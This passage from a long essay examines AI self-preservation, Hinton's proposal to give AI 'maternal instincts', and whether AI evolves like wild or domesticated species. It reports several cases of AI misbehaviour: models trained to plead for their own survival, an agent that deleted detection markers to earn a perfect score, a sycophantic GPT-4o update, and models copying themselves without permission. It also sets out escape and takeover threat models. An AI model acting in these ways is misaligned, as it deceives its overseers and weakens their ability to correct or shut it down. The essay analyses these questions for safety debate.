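Much of this evidence has a competing explanation. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of people who fear death and of fictional computers that refuse to be switched off. A model in a test that resembles such a story may continue the story. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) shows how easily a model can learn such behavior. After researchers trained models on short answers giving reasons why the model's continued operation mattered, such as the unfinished work a shutdown would lose, the models argued for their own survival in 36 longer test conversations about shutdown and replacement. In one example the researchers describe, the model pleaded its case but did not refuse to comply or deceive anyone.

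Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, reviewed 19 studies of models released up to mid-2025. They rate self-preservation as "weakly plausible" because role-play and obedience to instructions could still explain the results. The rating describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of self-preservation. None of the studies closely resembled real use. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) similarly notes that choosing to keep running in a benchmark does not show that a model has a motive to survive.

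However, imitation undermines Zador and LeCun's original argument that AI has no survival instinct because it did not evolve. Language models did not evolve, but they learn from text written by people and can reproduce the behaviour that evolution gave those people. LeCun made a similar point in his February 2026 reply to Bengio, where he called language models unsafe because they merely emulate the people who wrote their training text. His case for safety therefore depends on replacing language models with a different kind of machine, but the agents companies now deploy are mostly language models.

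## Parental care as a case of the weaker directing the stronger

Geoffrey Hinton argues that a baby controlling its mother is the only known case of a less intelligent being controlling a more intelligent one. If he is right, it is also the only precedent people have for living safely with machines more intelligent than themselves. Evolution gave people a desire to care for their young as well as a desire for status, and Hinton wants engineers to build something like the desire to care into AI.

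### How Hinton arrived at the claim

Korn's *Why the 'Godfather of AI' decided he had to 'blow the whistle'* reports that when Hinton left Google in May 2023, he knew of "very few examples" of a less intelligent thing controlling a more intelligent one, and had no solution to the danger he was warning about. In 2024 he repeated the remark on BBC Radio 4 and gave mother and child as an example. HotHardware's *Godfather Of AI Says Artificial Intelligence Could Destroy Humanity In 30 Years* reports that he attributed the child's control to instincts that had evolved over millions of years. The example offered little comfort at that point, since nothing comparable had shaped AI.

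By August 2025 Hinton had based a proposal on the example. At Ai4, an industry conference in Las Vegas, he said that companies would fail to keep AI submissive because much cleverer systems would find ways around any restriction. He wanted them to build "maternal instincts" into AI instead, and called a mother controlled by her baby "the only model we have". Egan also reports, in *The 'godfather of AI' reveals the only way humanity can survive*, that Hinton admitted he did not know how to do this technically.

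He has since repeated the proposal. In Toronto in spring 2026, he told an audience to think of AIs as mothers rather than executive assistants, and BetaKit quotes him calling this "the best I can do here, so far". In October 2026 he spoke at Starmus, a science festival in Tenerife. According to Cristina Magdaleno of the Spanish news agency EFE, he explained that a mother is far more capable than her child, but the child's crying can determine what she does because instinct drives her to respond.

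### Why a caring machine might keep its care

A superintelligent machine could presumably rewrite its own code, including whatever made it care about people. Hinton replies that it would not want to. A mother whose baby cries at night may wish she could sleep, but she would not choose to lose the instinct that wakes her, because she knows the baby would suffer. An AI that cared about people would protect that care for their sake, through the same instrumental convergence that leads Russell's coffee robot to protect itself so that it can fetch the coffee.

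The argument works only if the AI cares enough about people. Suppose it values humanity's survival at 10 and the resources it uses on people at 2, on the same scale. Suppose also that deleting its care would save those resources but leave a 50 per cent chance that it would let humanity die. By its current values, deletion would bring an expected loss of 5 and a gain of 2, so the AI would keep its care. If it valued humanity's survival at only 3, the expected loss would be 1.5 and it would delete the care. This may be why Hinton insists that AI must care about people more than about itself.

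The care also has to be genuine. In *Hinton Tells Me That Maternal Instincts Are Key to Preventing AI Takeover* (Zhao, 2025), Hinton gives three reasons why mothers look after babies: they cannot bear the crying, hormones reward them for nurturing, and they genuinely care. Only the third gives a mother a reason to keep her instincts. A mother who only disliked the crying could wear earplugs, and one who only wanted the hormonal reward could get it from a pill.

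By the same reasoning, an AI with a slightly wrong idea of what is good for people would guard that idea as firmly as a correct one. Hinton accepts that some AI "mothers" could go wrong, and expects others to restrain them. Like Boudry's obedient AI systems, these others could do so only if they were about as capable as the ones that had gone wrong.

### Why parents care for their young

Care is expensive. A parent that feeds and defends its young has less time and energy for itself and for later offspring. The British biologist William Hamilton explained in 1964 when natural selection favours such sacrifices. Helping a relative spreads the helper's genes if

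r × b > c.

Here c is the cost to the helper, b is the benefit to the relative, and r is their relatedness, the chance that a particular gene in one is also in the other because they inherited it from the same recent ancestor. The value of r is one half for parent and offspring and for full siblings, and one quarter for an aunt and her full sibling's young.

Suppose that defending a chick against a hawk raises the chick's chance of survival by 30 percentage points but exposes the defending bird to a 10 per cent risk of death, and that the bird and the chick would each raise the same number of young if they lived. If the bird is the chick's mother, relatedness times benefit (r × b) is 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15, which is more than 0.1, so selection favours defence. If she is its aunt, r × b is 0.075, so selection favours staying away. If the two are unrelated, r is zero, and no benefit to the chick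 is large enough for selection to favour defence.

Selection has given animals nervous systems that respond to particular signals, so they do not need to calculate any of this. Infants use those signals to get what they need. Mouse pups that roll out of the nest make ultrasonic calls, and their mother carries them back. Females that have never had pups mostly ignore the calls, but Bianca Marlin and colleagues (2015) found that the hormone oxytocin helped them start retrieving pups. Marc Bornstein and colleagues (2017) observed 684 human mothers in 11 countries and found that they typically responded to their baby's crying by picking the baby up, holding it and talking to it.

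Young birds beg with open mouths and loud calls. Parents cannot see how hungry a chick is, so they judge by its begging and bring more food when it begs harder. A chick can therefore keep two adults searching for insects from dawn to dusk, although it could neither force them to nor find the food itself.

### The limits of parental care

Parents and offspring want different amounts of care. The evolutionary biologist Robert Trivers explained why in *Parent–Offspring Conflict* (1974). Suppose an extra meal would raise a chick's chance of survival by 20 percentage points but lower a future full sibling's chance by 30. The mother is equally related to both, so she does better to refuse. The chick is half as related to its sibling as to itself, so the sibling's loss counts as only 15 points to the chick, and it does better to demand the meal. Mother and chick disagree whenever the chick's gain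 is smaller than the sibling's loss but larger than half of it.

Offspring therefore have a reason to exaggerate their needs, and parents to doubt some of their signals. Young mammals protest at weaning, and mothers push them away. A caring AI could face the same problem if people learned that it responded to distress. They would have a reason to exaggerate theirs, and the AI would have a reason to discount what they told it.

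Parents withdraw care altogether when the burden is great enough. Burying beetles raise their larvae on the carcass of a small animal and eat some of them if the carcass can't feed them all. The anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy collected the evidence on humans and other primates in *Mother Nature* (1999). Mothers in many societies have abandoned or killed newborns, especially when they were poor, had no help or already had another infant to feed. In eighteenth- and nineteenth-century Europe, parents left many thousands of babies a year at foundling homes, where a large share died. Hrdy argues that human mothers are unusually sensitive to how much help they can expect, because human children need more than one person can easily provide.

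Hinton told Zhao that a mother's care is unconditional, meaning that it does not depend on the child's intelligence or ability. The evidence does not support this as a general rule. Most mothers are devoted to their children, but natural selection shaped that devotion to vary with how much it demands of the mother. An AI that faithfully copied maternal care might abandon people when caring for them demanded too much, so engineers would have to build something more dependable than maternal care.

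### Whether babies are the only example

Weaker organisms control stronger ones in several other ways, sometimes by deceiving or harming them rather than because the stronger organism defers.

#### Cuckoos

A female common cuckoo lays her egg in the nest of a smaller bird, such as a reed warbler. The cuckoo chick pushes the warblers' own eggs or chicks out of the nest, and the warblers then feed it until it weighs several times as much as they do.

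*Signals of need in parent–offspring communication and their exploitation by the common cuckoo* (Rebecca Kilner, David Noble and Nicholas Davies, 1999) showed how a single cuckoo chick gets so much food from reed warblers. The warblers decide how hard to work based on the total area of open mouths in the nest and the rate of begging calls. A cuckoo chick needs about as much food as four warbler chicks but has only one mouth. It compensates by calling so fast that it sounds like a whole brood.

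The cuckoo deceives the warblers by producing signals that trigger behaviour that evolved to serve their own young. Such control can fail once the stronger side learns to detect the deception. In Australia, Naomi Langmore and colleagues (2003) found that superb fairy-wrens abandoned nearly 40 per cent of the nests that held only a Horsfield's bronze-cuckoo chick. People who relied on tricking a superintelligent AI would likewise depend on it never noticing.

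#### Cats

Pet cats get food from a far more intelligent species. Karen McComb and colleagues (2009), in *The cry embedded within the purr*, recorded ten cats purring while asking for food and at other times. Fifty people listened, and even those who had never owned a cat tended to rate the food-seeking purrs as more urgent and less pleasant. These purrs contained a high-pitched element similar in frequency to a baby's cry. When the researchers removed it, listeners found the purrs less urgent.

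The sound may exploit a sensitivity that evolved for babies, but the owner knows that the animal is a cat and feeds it anyway. This deference is the best counterexample to Hinton's "only", because cats and people are not close relatives. But it is narrow, since the cat influences when it eats, while the owner decides where it lives, whether it can breed and often when it dies. Cats without a willing owner have no such influence, and American animal shelters put down hundreds of thousands of cats and dogs a year.

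#### Parasites

The widest gap in intelligence is between some parasites and their hosts. *Toxoplasma gondii*, a single-celled organism, can infect rats but reproduces sexually only in cats. Manuel Berdoy, Joanne Webster and David Macdonald (2000) found that infected rats lost their usual aversion to the smell of cats, and some seemed to prefer it. This probably helps the parasite reach a cat.

The infection changes the rat's behaviour from within, rather than through deference or deception, and it only harms the rat. Engineers can similarly alter an AI model's internal workings without being more intelligent than the model. They keep control only while they have that access and understand what their changes do.

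Hinton's claim is therefore wrong if "control" means any influence over a stronger party's behaviour, but much closer to the truth if "control" means that the stronger party makes great sacrifices for the weaker one. Pets are the main exception among the examples here. LeCun's assistants would be another, if machines could be like them.

### Care without shared genes

AI shares no genes with people, so relatedness (r) is zero and Hamilton's rule gives no reason to expect it to care about them. Someone would have to train it to care. The reed warblers show that care without relatedness is possible in principle, because an animal's care responds to signals rather than to genes. Human adoptive parents are a happier example, since they often love children who are unrelated to them.

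The difficulty is maintaining care once it exists. Animal parents that neglect their young leave fewer descendants, so natural selection acts against neglect in every generation. With AI, people would have to select against neglect themselves, for instance by giving caring systems the rewards and repairs in Lo and Zhao's model.

Training could also produce a machine that responds to signs of wellbeing instead of wellbeing itself. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, one of its chatbot models, because the updated model flattered users and agreed with them too readily. The company said a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had contributed to the problem. The model had become better at earning approval without benefiting its users more, much as a reed warbler responds to fast begging calls whether or not they come from its own chicks.

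It would be hard to check whether an AI's care was real. At Starmus, Hinton warned of a "Volkswagen effect". Volkswagen's diesel engines detected emissions tests and ran more cleanly during them, and an AI that recognised a test could likewise act caringly until the test ended. He thinks people have limited time to solve this. In August 2026 he said people might still manage to make AI benevolent because "we're still in control" (Egan, 2026, *Godfather of AI*).

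A mother also cares much more about her own child than about other children. An AI that cared this way about its user, or about one company's customers, could be dangerous to everyone else. Governments still have a common interest in preventing an AI takeover. Hinton hopes that if American or Chinese scientists learned how to give AI maternal instincts, this could become a basis for international cooperation (GZERO Media, 2025).

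### Whether there is a maternal instinct to copy

Some critics doubt that there is a single instinct for engineers to imitate. Harrison Dupré points out in *The "Godfather of AI" Has a Bizarre Plan to Save Humanity* that many women do not feel connected to their baby immediately and that attachment often develops over time. She cites the journalist Chelsea Conaboy, who argues that men constructed the idea of an automatic female instinct and presented it as science.

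Research on other mammals supports part of this criticism. Moyer's *The Deep Misogyny of the "Maternal Instinct"* discusses experiments by the psychologist Jay Rosenblatt, who found that maternal behaviour in rats depends on exposure to pups as well as on the hormones of pregnancy. Even male rats began to look after pups after several days with them. In an interview with Early Childhood Matters (2025), Hrdy describes a long-overlooked potential for nurturing in men and argues that shared childcare helped make humans cooperative.

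These findings are a stronger objection to the word "maternal" than to Hinton's plan. If males and unrelated adults can learn to care through experience, care does not depend on giving birth, and a machine might learn it too. But a rat that learns to care for pups starts with a brain that evolved for the task. Nobody knows whether training can give a neural network an equivalent starting point.

### Babies grow up

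Parental care usually declines and then ends as the young become independent. Most young mammals need milk for weeks or months and then feed themselves. Humans would not outgrow their dependence on a superintelligent AI in this way, so its care would have to last indefinitely. The closest human precedent is a parent who looks after a severely disabled child for life. Many parents do this, which shows that care can continue even when the child will never become independent, but they usually rely on relatives or the state for help.

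Parental care is also largely meant to help children grow up. Parents make decisions for a small child partly so that it can later make its own. On one of his slides in Toronto, Hinton wrote that a motherly AI would want people "to realize their full but rather limited potential". On that view, people would remain dependent on the AI, even if it treated them kindly.

### A baby does not govern

A baby can get its mother out of bed, but it can't choose where the family lives or replace her. It controls her only in that its needs determine much of what she does. Hinton accepts this, and told Zhao that "we are the babies" and that technology leaders would probably resist the idea because they assume humans must always be in control.

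The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li objected at the 2025 conference that Hinton had framed the problem wrongly. She wants AI that preserves human dignity and agency, and said nobody should be asked to give up their dignity. Her objection applies even if the AI mother is perfectly kind, because it concerns who makes the decisions rather than how well people live.

The same issue became a public dispute in November 2026. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026), published by Axios on 25 November, reported that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had come to think that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article relied on unnamed people familiar with internal discussions. It also quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying in February that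 people would really want to hand "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Rival executives had already spoken against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future." The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI* reports that he also called it "a terrible sales pitch" to offer people a cure for cancer in return for all their agency and control. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Mills that the expectation of a handover was "extraordinarily common" in AI safety circles, though not everyone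 who expected a handover thought it would be good. Elon Musk repeated his prediction that humans would become "like pet Labradors".

Amodei replied the same day in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will, and said that handing governance to AI was "a terrible idea". He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that even if they were right, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He accused some rival executives of repeating slogans about human control while building much the same products. Castro (2026) writes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* that Axios stood by its report.

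Amodei defends his position by distinguishing governing society from completing a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He has mixed views on automating tasks and wants to limit some of it, especially using AI to build its own successors. The distinction is reasonable for any one task, but many delegated tasks could together amount to government. Castro quotes the historian Yuval Noah Harari, who fears that people will stop understanding finance, politics and science while the systems that run them continue to work. Elected governments would remain in place without understanding what those systems do, like the minister who cannot follow the staff's arguments.

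Some people who expect a handover imagine a larger role for humans than a baby has. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff* predicts that, if the handover goes well, AIs will show people different proposals, ask for their opinions and revise the proposals in response. People would influence the proposals, but the AIs would still decide which questions to ask and how much weight to give the answers.

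Amodei, Altman and Wang all reject, at least in public, the role that Hinton proposes for humanity. But they are mostly saying what people should want, and Hinton is predicting how much power people will be able to keep. If nobody can control a much more intelligent machine, as he believes, wanting humans to govern will not be enough to keep them in charge. If he is wrong, people who accepted the position of a baby would give up power unnecessarily, and they might be unable to take it back from a machine that later stopped caring.

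## Whether AI evolves like a wild or a domesticated species

Writers who expect AI to evolve disagree about whether it will evolve more like wild animals or like dogs. Even if engineers give AI systems a real concern for people, that concern might fade over the years if systems without it end up with more copies. Selfishness spread among wild animals in much this way, without anyone intending it. Dogs evolved too, but people decided which dogs bred, and most dogs are gentle with people.

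### The conditions for natural selection

In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions: individuals vary, offspring tend to resemble their parents, and some variants leave more offspring than others. The conditions do not mention genes, so they can apply to languages or machines. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that AI systems will satisfy all three. They can, but not in the way that wild animals do:

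- Variation: Companies train many different models, and customers adapt them to their own purposes. Animals vary through mutation and the mixing of parents' genes. A digital copy is normally exact, so nearly all differences between AI systems come from changes that people or other AI systems make on purpose.
- Inheritance: Developers reuse code, training data and methods from earlier models. But Boudry and Friederich point out in *The Selfish Machine?* that AI companies also borrow ideas from rivals and sometimes replace a whole design at once. Family lines become tangled, and natural selection has less to work on.
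- Differences in reproduction: A popular model runs on more computers and has more successors than an unpopular one. Today people make nearly all of these copies.

Copying alone is not enough. Most computer viruses multiply without passing on new variations, so they spread but hardly evolve.

An equation that George Price published in 1970 separates the effect of selection from the effect of changes made between one generation and the next:

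change in average z = Cov(w, z) ÷ w̄ + E(w × Δz) ÷ w̄

Here z is how much of a trait an individual has, w is the number of copies it leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference in the trait between an individual and its copies. Cov (covariance) measures whether individuals with more of the trait leave more copies, and E means the average over all individuals. The last term is often small in animals but can be large in AI, because developers can retrain a system before they release its successor.

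Suppose half of all AI agents hide their mistakes from customers. This makes them look reliable, so customers order three new copies of each of these agents and two of each honest one. If the new copies replace the old, this selection raises the share that hide mistakes from 50 to 60 per cent. If developers then find a quarter of the new copies that hide mistakes and retrain them to be honest, the share falls to 45 per cent.

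If this continues, the share settles at 25 per cent. To eliminate the habit, developers would have to correct at least a third of the systems that have it in every generation. The three conditions are therefore enough for selection to act on AI, but they don't guarantee that it will overcome developers' corrections.

### Hendrycks's argument

Hendrycks thinks that competition will prevent people from correcting it well enough. His argument runs roughly as follows:

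1. Companies and armed forces that hand more work to AI outperform those that hand over less, so competition pushes all of them to do it. Supervisors who find nothing to correct for months stop checking.
2. Users give their agents different limits. One company tells its agent never to break the law, while another tells its agent not to get caught. The agent with the looser limit has more options, so it tends to achieve more.
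3. Other companies copy the successful agents. Agents that deceive people, gain influence or are hard to switch off therefore spread, even if nobody wanted these traits.
4. AI generations can be very short, so small advantages add up quickly.
5. Once AI systems design their own successors, people lose most of their remaining influence over which traits spread.

An agent doesn't need to plan any of this. If an office depends so heavily on one system that switching it off would stop all work, the office will probably keep it, whatever the system's goals are. The argument therefore does not rely on instrumental convergence.

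Hendrycks also doubts that AI systems would help people for the reasons animals help each other. People may eventually have little to offer a superior AI in return for its help, and AI systems would have far more in common with one another than with humans. Competition between groups can favour cooperation within each group, but a group of AI systems might do better without human members.

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" if it spreads an individual's own information at the expense of others, with or without intent. An AI system that takes over someone's job can therefore count as selfish even if it has no idea that the person exists. Such a broad definition makes it easier to show that selection favours selfish AI, but harder to conclude that selfish AI would try to overthrow anyone.

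His historical evidence is also indirect. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the world chess champion in 1997, followed rules that people could inspect. Later programs such as AlphaZero taught themselves to play, and language models acquired abilities that their developers had not expected. At each stage, developers accepted systems they understood less well in return for better performance. This shows that competition can erode a useful safeguard, developers' understanding of their systems, but a system that is hard to understand is not necessarily selfish.

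People, unlike nature, can choose which AI systems to copy, but Hendrycks argues that competition often leaves them little real choice. A manager who prefers a safer agent may still buy the more ruthless one to avoid losing business to a competitor. Hendrycks therefore considers nearly all commercial AI development a form of natural selection. He does not think the outcome is inevitable, and recommends better training objectives, internal checks on AI behaviour, and institutions that reduce competition.

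### The case for domestication

Boudry and Friederich accept that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He relies on the broad sense, which includes breeding, to show that selection will act on AI. He then predicts selfishness, which is typical of unguided selection.

Boudry and Friederich distinguish wild from domesticated evolution using the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith's "Darwinian space", whose dimensions measure how closely a population's evolution resembles the standard case in nature. These dimensions include how accurately individuals copy themselves, whether small changes have small effects, and how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than on luck. Boudry and Friederich add a dimension for how far intelligent agents direct the process. Aircraft designs evolve, for example, but engineers understand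 enough physics to predict which changes will help. The more such foresight guides selection, the less Darwinian the process is and the less reason there is to expect selfishness.

They therefore compare AI to domesticated animals, which biologists usually define as animals whose reproduction people control. Breeders have selected many dogs for obedience and low aggression, and when a dog attacks someone, people often kill it or keep it from breeding. By this standard AI is domesticated, because companies decide which models to develop, release and withdraw. For example, OpenAI chose to develop GPT-5 as a successor to GPT-4.

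Boudry and Friederich stress that a domesticated species can still be dangerous. People have bred dogs to fight, and an army could breed AI systems to kill. Such systems would be dangerous to their targets even though they did what their breeders wanted.

Market competition worries Boudry and Friederich less than it worries Hendrycks. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer because passengers want safety and governments require it. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am airliner over Lockerbie exposed serious security failures, and the resulting legal settlements contributed to the airline's bankruptcy. Nuclear power also became safer as companies developed it. Boudry and Friederich admit that AI is harder to regulate, because it has many more uses and even its designers do not fully understand it. But breeders worked for thousands of years without understanding genes, and sometimes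 got unpleasant surprises, such as poisonous potatoes.

The comparison with airlines works only for dangers that customers can see. Everyone notices a plane crash, but in the worked example customers could not see what the agents were doing, so they preferred agents that hid their mistakes. Their choices spread a trait they would have rejected if they had known about it. Charles Darwin allowed for such cases with "unconscious selection", in which people keep the animals they like best without meaning to change the breed. He placed it between deliberate breeding and natural selection. Much of the AI market probably belongs in this middle category, and neither wild animals nor carefully bred dogs are a good guide to it.

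Boudry and Friederich concede to Hendrycks that if AI systems copied themselves without human supervision and competed for computing power and money, selection could make them selfish, and this would be a grave danger. They compare this to domesticated animals going feral, escaping and breeding on their own. They add that very intelligent AI systems might direct their own evolution after escaping, so selection would still not be blind. But that offers people little protection, because the AI systems, rather than people, would be guiding selection.

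### Two digital experiments

In digital evolution, the key question is who decides which programs reproduce. The answer differs sharply between two well-known experiments.

#### Tierra

The biologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, a computer world in which programs evolve without a preset goal, and described it in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms*. He began with a single program of 80 instructions that could only copy itself. Its descendants competed for processor time and for space in a memory that held about 60,000 instructions. Random copying errors produced new variants. When the memory was about 80 per cent full, the system began to delete programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that made the most errors.

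Parasites soon appeared. A single error could produce a program of only 45 instructions, without the part needed for copying. It survived by running a neighbour's copying instructions. Some hosts then evolved resistance, and a parasite of 51 instructions evolved that overcame it.

Other programs captured the parasites' processor time and used it to copy themselves, which drove the parasites extinct. The descendants of these programs became so similar that they depended on one another to reproduce, until programs of only 27 instructions invaded and exploited their cooperation.

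Ray had not designed the parasites or cheats, but he influenced the results by setting the error rate and the rules for deletion and for sharing processor time. Small programs had an advantage if every program got the same amount of time. Under rules that favoured large programs, those in one run grew to more than 23,000 instructions. Ray also kept the programs inside a simulated computer whose language ordinary machines do not use, because programs evolving on real computers might be hard to eradicate.

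Tierra shows that exploitation can evolve in software without intelligence or any wish to dominate. But its programs were tiny and were selected only for how well they copied themselves, whereas commercial AI systems are copied mainly because people find them useful.

#### The Darwin Gödel Machine

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which AI agents rewrite their own code. The system started with one programming agent that used a fixed language model. In each round, it picked an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. That agent studied records of its own test results, proposed an improvement and changed its code to produce a new agent. The system tested the new agent and kept it only if it worked and could still edit code.

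After 80 rounds, the best agent solved 50 per cent of a set of tasks from SWE-bench, which tests whether agents can repair faults in real software, compared with 20 per cent for the original agent. On Polyglot, which tests programming in several languages, the score rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The agents' changes to themselves included better editing tools and making several attempts at a task, then choosing the best. Progress was slower when the researchers stopped the part that made the changes from improving, or kept only the latest agent instead of an archive.

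The agents produced the variation, but people controlled selection. Zhang and colleagues chose the tests and set the rules for keeping agents and choosing parents, and the agents could not change those rules. They also ran everything in isolation with time limits, and found no sign of malicious behaviour.

Even so, selection can favor an agent that scores well on a test without doing what the test is meant to measure. In 2025, Sakana AI, a company involved in the work, described a separate trial meant to stop agents from falsely claiming to have used software tools. One agent got a perfect score by removing the markers the researchers used to detect such claims. The researchers noticed because they could trace every change.

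Newer systems leave less of the process to people. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley–Gödel Machine, which guides its search with a measure based on whole branches of the family tree. *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026) mentions systems that can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves. An agent that can change how it improves still does not control its own reproduction if people choose the tests and decide which agents to keep. It would gain much more control if it could also change the tests.

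| Population | What produces new variants | What decides which ones reproduce |
|---|---|---|
| Wild animals | Mutation and mating | Success in their environment |
| Pedigree dogs | Mutation and matings that people arrange | Breeders' preferences |
| Tierra | Random errors at rates Ray set | Competition for memory and processor time |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Agents that rewrite their own code | Tests and rules that researchers fixed |
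| Commercial AI models | Mainly developers and training | Companies, customers and governments |

### The 2026 exchange in PNAS

The biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels published a warning titled *Evolvable AI* in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) on 20 April 2026. The paper distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which people set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment without human control. The Darwin Gödel Machine is a breeder scenario, and Tierra is close to an ecosystem, though a confined one.

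The distinction resembles the one between domesticated and feral AI, but Müller and colleagues do not find domestication reassuring. They argue that people bred cows for milk and sheep for wool, which don't help an animal escape, but are breeding AI for intelligence, which could help it escape. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a summary from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, similarly contrasts farm animals, which became easier to control over thousands of years of breeding, with AI, which may become better at deceiving people and escaping as it is selected for intelligence.

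Müller and colleagues also warn that imperfect control selects for whatever evades it. Suppose each copy of an escaped program makes ten new ones, and defenders delete 99 per cent of them. Each copy then leaves only 0.1 surviving copies on average, so the program soon dies out. But if a rare variant is harder to detect and defenders delete only half of its copies, each copy of the variant leaves five survivors on average, and the variant spreads.

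Such a program need not be very intelligent. The rabies virus has no brain, yet it changes the behaviour of the mammals it infects. AI could also evolve faster than any virus, because it can pass on what it has learned and improve itself by design. Müller and colleagues therefore want complete, centralised human control over AI reproduction. They fear that AI could otherwise cause a "major transition" in evolution, a change on the scale of the origin of multicellular life, and replace or dominate humans. According to Open Forum's *The evolution of AI* (2026), only seven or eight such transitions have occurred in nearly four billion years.

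#### Boudry's commentary

Boudry replied in a PNAS commentary, *Domesticated, not feral*, which condensed a longer essay he had published online. He agrees that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous but denies that it is close. His 2026 Quillette article, *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral*, states his main point: "Everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction."

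In the longer essay, Boudry rejects the claim that breeding for intelligence weakens control. After decades of improvement, chess programs easily beat every grandmaster but are no harder to switch off than the early ones. But skill at chess is more like milk or wool, because it does not help a program deceive its owner or break into a computer. Companies want general AI agents to write software, persuade customers and work unsupervised, and these abilities could help an agent escape. Boudry is right that ability does not create a motive, but if a motive did arise from some other source, breeding for intelligence would have made it more dangerous. The claim by Müller and colleagues holds in this weaker form.

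The two sides also disagree about what it means for AI to have many breeders. Müller and colleagues, whom Boudry quotes, argue that a company may select for docility while online platforms select for engagement and criminals for offensive skill. They say the situation looks more like ecology than farming when anyone can copy and change a model. Boudry answers that dogs and crops also had thousands of independent breeders. He thinks breeders with different goals make it less likely that all AI will turn out selfish.

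This argument holds for traits that only some users want, but it is weaker for traits that help a system spread whatever its use. A companion chatbot, an accounting agent and a military drone have little in common, but all three will probably last longer if they are hard to replace.

Boudry also argues that AI companies select against deception by retraining models that show it. He cites the writer Will Rinehart, who finds that models have scored better on alignment tests over time because competition has rewarded better alignment tools. This improvement is evidence for domestication if the tests really measure alignment. Boudry expects that even escaped AI would face a long arms race rather than win outright, by analogy with predators and parasites.

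#### The reply

In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry appeal to the precautionary principle, under which uncertainty is no excuse for delaying protection against grave harm. They argue that people can test only the outward behaviour of complex AI systems, so a rare but catastrophic fault could go unnoticed. They also say that deception, whether evolved or trained, could give AI power over people and help it reproduce. AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, sometimes without permission. Müller and colleagues accept that this ability did not evolve but think it could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin.

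Boudry responded online that precaution can also do harm. Fear of nuclear power, for instance, led countries to burn more fossil fuel, and the air pollution killed people. He added that dog breeders also judged only outward behaviour until recently. He considers talk of deception misleading, because a deployed language model's future does not depend on whether it fools anyone.

That argument works for a single conversation but not for training. If human raters reward a false answer because it sounds convincing, training makes similar answers more likely in the next version. Deceptive behaviour can therefore spread even if no model has a stake in its own survival.

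Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-copying AI agents. Both sides therefore favour the most important safeguard, and they still disagree mainly about how urgent the danger is.

#### Rana and Singh's thresholds

A ban requires some way to recognise an AI system that can evolve. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, published in PNAS on 10 July, propose that regulators examine five properties of the whole system, not just the model at its centre:

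- whether it can create new copies or instances of itself;
- whether its prompts, memories, tools or code persist and pass to later versions;
- whether it can vary, for example by rewriting its code or merging with another model;
- whether something rewards some variants over others, such as test scores, sales or success at avoiding detection;
- whether it can act on the outside world through web browsers, rented computers, robots or institutions.

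They want developers to keep records of descent for prompts, memories, tools and models, much as breeders keep pedigrees. They would also bar agents from acquiring computing power or deploying themselves without supervision, and require tests before release to confirm that people can shut the system down.

These rules make the distinction between breeders and ecosystems easier to apply, because inspectors can check whether an agent can rent a computer. But Rana and Singh don't say how much variation or independence would be too much, so most of their thresholds are bans rather than numerical limits. Many ordinary AI agents already have memory, tools and web access, so a regulator would have to decide which combinations are dangerous.

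### What domestication did to animals

#### The Siberian foxes

The most famous domestication experiment began in 1959 in Novosibirsk, Siberia. The Soviet geneticist Dmitri Belyaev wanted to know whether selection for tameness alone could turn foxes into something like dogs. Lyudmila Trut, who worked with him and later led the project, described the results in 1999. The researchers started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. In each generation they tested how young foxes reacted to people and bred only the tamest, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females.

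By the sixth generation, a few foxes whimpered for attention and licked the researchers like dogs. Such foxes made up 18 per cent of the pups in the tenth generation, 35 per cent in the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time Trut wrote. The researchers did not train the foxes and limited their contact with people, so the change was largely genetic. The institute also bred a separate line for aggression, and those foxes became more hostile. Strong selection can therefore change behaviour quickly in the direction the breeder chooses, as Boudry and Friederich's comparison requires.

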